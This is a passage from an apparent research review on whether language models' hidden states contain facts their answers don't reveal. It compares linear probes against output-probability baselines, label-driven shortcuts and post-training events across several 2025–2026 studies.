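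Second, Aijaz and colleagues argue that their probe also identifies these facts as unknown from the hidden states. But they trained the probe to predict whether the model produced the answer, so it can't provide independent evidence that the facts are absent. The probe also reads only the question, so it doesn't test whether the model would favour the right answer over a wrong one.

More reasoning recovered some of the facts, but most remained unknown. When Gemma-4-12B reasoned before answering, the share of known facts rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. With gpt-oss-120B, raising the reasoning effort from low to high used about 20 times as many tokens and increased the known share in Arabic from 11.5% to 16.1%. Many answers at high effort ran out of tokens, and the figures exclude questions with too few valid answers.

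These results are closer to those of Gekhman and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. In Gekhman and colleagues' stricter test, the probe ranked the right answer first for only about 13% of the questions that the model never answered correctly in 1,000 samples, or 7.2% of all questions. Most answers that a model never gives may be missing, or at least out of a linear probe's reach, while a minority are hidden. The proportions could differ for Aijaz and colleagues' facts, since no one has ranked candidate answers for those.

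Aijaz and colleagues add that the distinction makes no practical difference if nobody can extract the fact. That is reasonable for a developer deciding when to fetch a document, but the distinction matters to someone checking whether a model has retained private or dangerous information, because a different prompt or further training might lead the model to reveal it.

### How much is already in the output probabilities?

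A model can give a wrong answer even when its output probabilities contain the information needed for the right one. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from premises in the prompt. Half did, and the other half contained one change that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures it hadn't seen in training.

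They then looked at the margin, the model's score for YES minus its score for NO just before it answers. Every margin was positive, so the model always answered YES. But valid conclusions still tended to have larger margins, and the margin alone separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. Moving the threshold corrected many of the errors, as it does for a probe whose threshold has shifted. A threshold fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage over the margin was 0.076 in this model and only 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

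Villuri and colleagues use the two AUROCs to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than guessing:

| Probe | Margin | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | the threshold is in the wrong place |
| high | near 0.5 | the hidden states contain a verdict that the output doesn't |
| low | low | no verdict that a linear probe can find |

On a task about positions in a maze, both scores were low for long paths (0.58 for the probe and 0.54 for the margin). The probe's lead was larger for short paths, where it scored 0.70 and the margin scored 0.59.

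A misplaced threshold can't explain the gaps in K, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change their order. Gekhman and colleagues also included the equivalent of the margin, since they computed P(True) from the model's scores for only two tokens, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". But Villuri and colleagues gave the model the premises, while Gekhman and colleagues tested its recall.

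A more serious problem is that *Inside-Out* tested only three output scores, although its definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible one. It also didn't optimise its prompts, and a better prompt for judging answers might close part of the gap with the probe.

The choice of output score also matters for other claims of this kind. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the differences between hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to fifty questions, then scored new answers by their inner product with this average. They reported large gains over scoring each answer by the probability that the model assigns to its text after the question.

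That baseline is weak because it can favour common phrases and the model scores each answer without seeing the others. A direction could beat it even if a better output score, such as P(True), would have ranked the answers just as well. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so the gains reported under the first title shouldn't count as evidence of hidden knowledge.

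A probe can also outperform the model's output by detecting differences in wording between right and wrong answers. Villuri and colleagues ruled this out in their maze task by using the true endpoint of one path as the wrong answer for another. A probe given only the candidate answer scored 0.500, no better than guessing.

Hidden states sometimes add information to a strong output baseline. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding them raised the AUROC for spotting wrong multiple-choice answers by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. On a second task, which tested whether identifiers exist in a database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004. That task left little room for improvement, since for Qwen the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983.

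### What the labels teach the probe

When researchers train a probe to predict whether answers are true, the labels come from the world, not the model, so the probe can learn a rule that the model doesn't have. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's hidden states must reflect whether it will refuse, because the model itself determines that, but need not reflect whether its answer is correct, because that also depends on the world. In the paper's tests on small models, hidden states predicted correctness at most 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, a difference within the noise.

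Suppose a model never learned which record label a jazz band belongs to, but its hidden states reflect whether a band and a label share a genre. The candidates are two jazz labels, one of which is correct, and two rock labels. A probe trained on other bands can learn from their correct answers that a label is more likely to be right if it shares the band's genre. It would rank the correct label above both rock labels and tie it with the other jazz label, so K would be 2/3. The model represents the genres, but the probe learned from its training answers how to use them to choose a label.

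*Revealing economic facts* (2025) finds that a linear probe trained on hidden states, with only a few dozen labelled examples, often estimates economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers do, especially for less common statistics. The result held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. But the probe's estimates could be good even if the language model never learned the statistic. For example, if the hidden state for a region reflects its wealth and industries, a few dozen labels could be enough for the probe to learn how those relate to unemployment. The paper also reports better estimates than the written answers without any labels for the statistic being estimated, but the probe could still have learned much of the pattern from related statistics.

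BBQ, the bias benchmark in Park and colleagues' study, shows how training labels could produce a large gap between a model's answers and a probe's. The correct option for about half of the BBQ questions is "undetermined". Llama chose it only 13–27% of the time, while the knowledge probes chose it 38–51% of the time. The probes may have detected a judgement that Llama's answers did not reflect. They may also have learned from their training labels that "undetermined" is often correct, which Llama had no way to learn.

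Gekhman and colleagues took two precautions against such effects. They kept the subjects and answers in the training set separate from those in the test set, so that the probe couldn't reuse a fact it had learned from the labels. They also trained it only on questions whose greedy answer was correct, and paired that answer with a wrong one sampled at a high temperature. If they had used the model's own answer to every question, most correct answers would have come from known questions and most wrong ones from unknown questions. The probe could then have learned to recognise familiar questions, which would not help it choose between answers to the same question.

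Greedy answers are usually more probable than answers sampled at a high temperature, so the probe in this design might have learned to detect probable answers rather than correct ones. But that would not explain why it ranked some correct answers first when the model gave them a probability below 1%.

To check how much a classifier could learn from the training text alone, the researchers trained classifiers on the words of the question and answer and on the model's input embeddings. On new questions, these were right 49–51% of the time, about the same as guessing (50%), while the probe was right 64% of the time. This is good evidence that the probe uses something the model computed, but it doesn't rule out the record-label example, because a simple word-based classifier may not learn which bands and labels share a genre.

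A frozen text encoder that represents general meaning is a harder baseline to beat. Villuri and colleagues found that such an encoder reached 0.642 on the logic task, far below the probe's 0.964. This comparison is useful only if the encoder is too weak to work out the logic itself. A probe on the hidden states of Phi-3.5, another language model, reached 0.990 on the same conclusions, presumably because Phi-3.5 can work out the logic, so that result does not show whether Qwen also did.

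Labels can also mislead in the other direction when a program marks the model's answers by rough rules. Villuri and colleagues report that such labels can create a signal for probes that persists on new data. When models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness on new data at least as well as probes did.

### Facts the model has never seen

*LUMOS* compares facts that were in the training data with facts that weren't. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and tests entities that appear exactly once in that data against events from after the models' release. For the entities, the 7-billion-parameter model chose the right option 54% of the time, while a linear probe for correctness scored 84%. *LUMOS* interprets this gap as knowledge that the model fails to retrieve.

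The two percentages measure different things, as *LUMOS* warns. Suppose a model knew half the answers, had no trace of the others, and never guessed correctly. Its accuracy would be about 50%, and a probe that perfectly predicted its errors would score 100%, even though there would be no hidden facts.

The comparison with later events is more useful. The same model's probe scored 80–83% on material from the model's training data and 61–64% on later events, which suggests that the signal depends on what the model has learned. But the researchers had removed any later event that one of three models described correctly in 11 attempts. The model probably guessed most of its correct choices on the remaining questions. No probe could predict such guesses well, so the filter may explain part of the drop.

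These baselines address different explanations, so a probe can pass one and fail another:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score from the model's output | The output already contains the information | Probe's K higher by 12.5–57% for Gekhman and colleagues; probe's AUROC higher by 0.008 to 0.076 on the logic task for Villuri and colleagues |
| Answers without questions | Right answers have a different style | 0.500 on the maze task for Villuri and colleagues |
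| Words of the question and answer | Training facts or wording carry over | About 50%, against 64% for the probe, for Gekhman and colleagues |
| Frozen text encoder | General associations are enough | 0.642, against 0.964 for the probe, for Villuri and colleagues |
| Events after training | The probe works without the model having learned the fact | 61–64%, against 80–83% on training material, in *LUMOS* |
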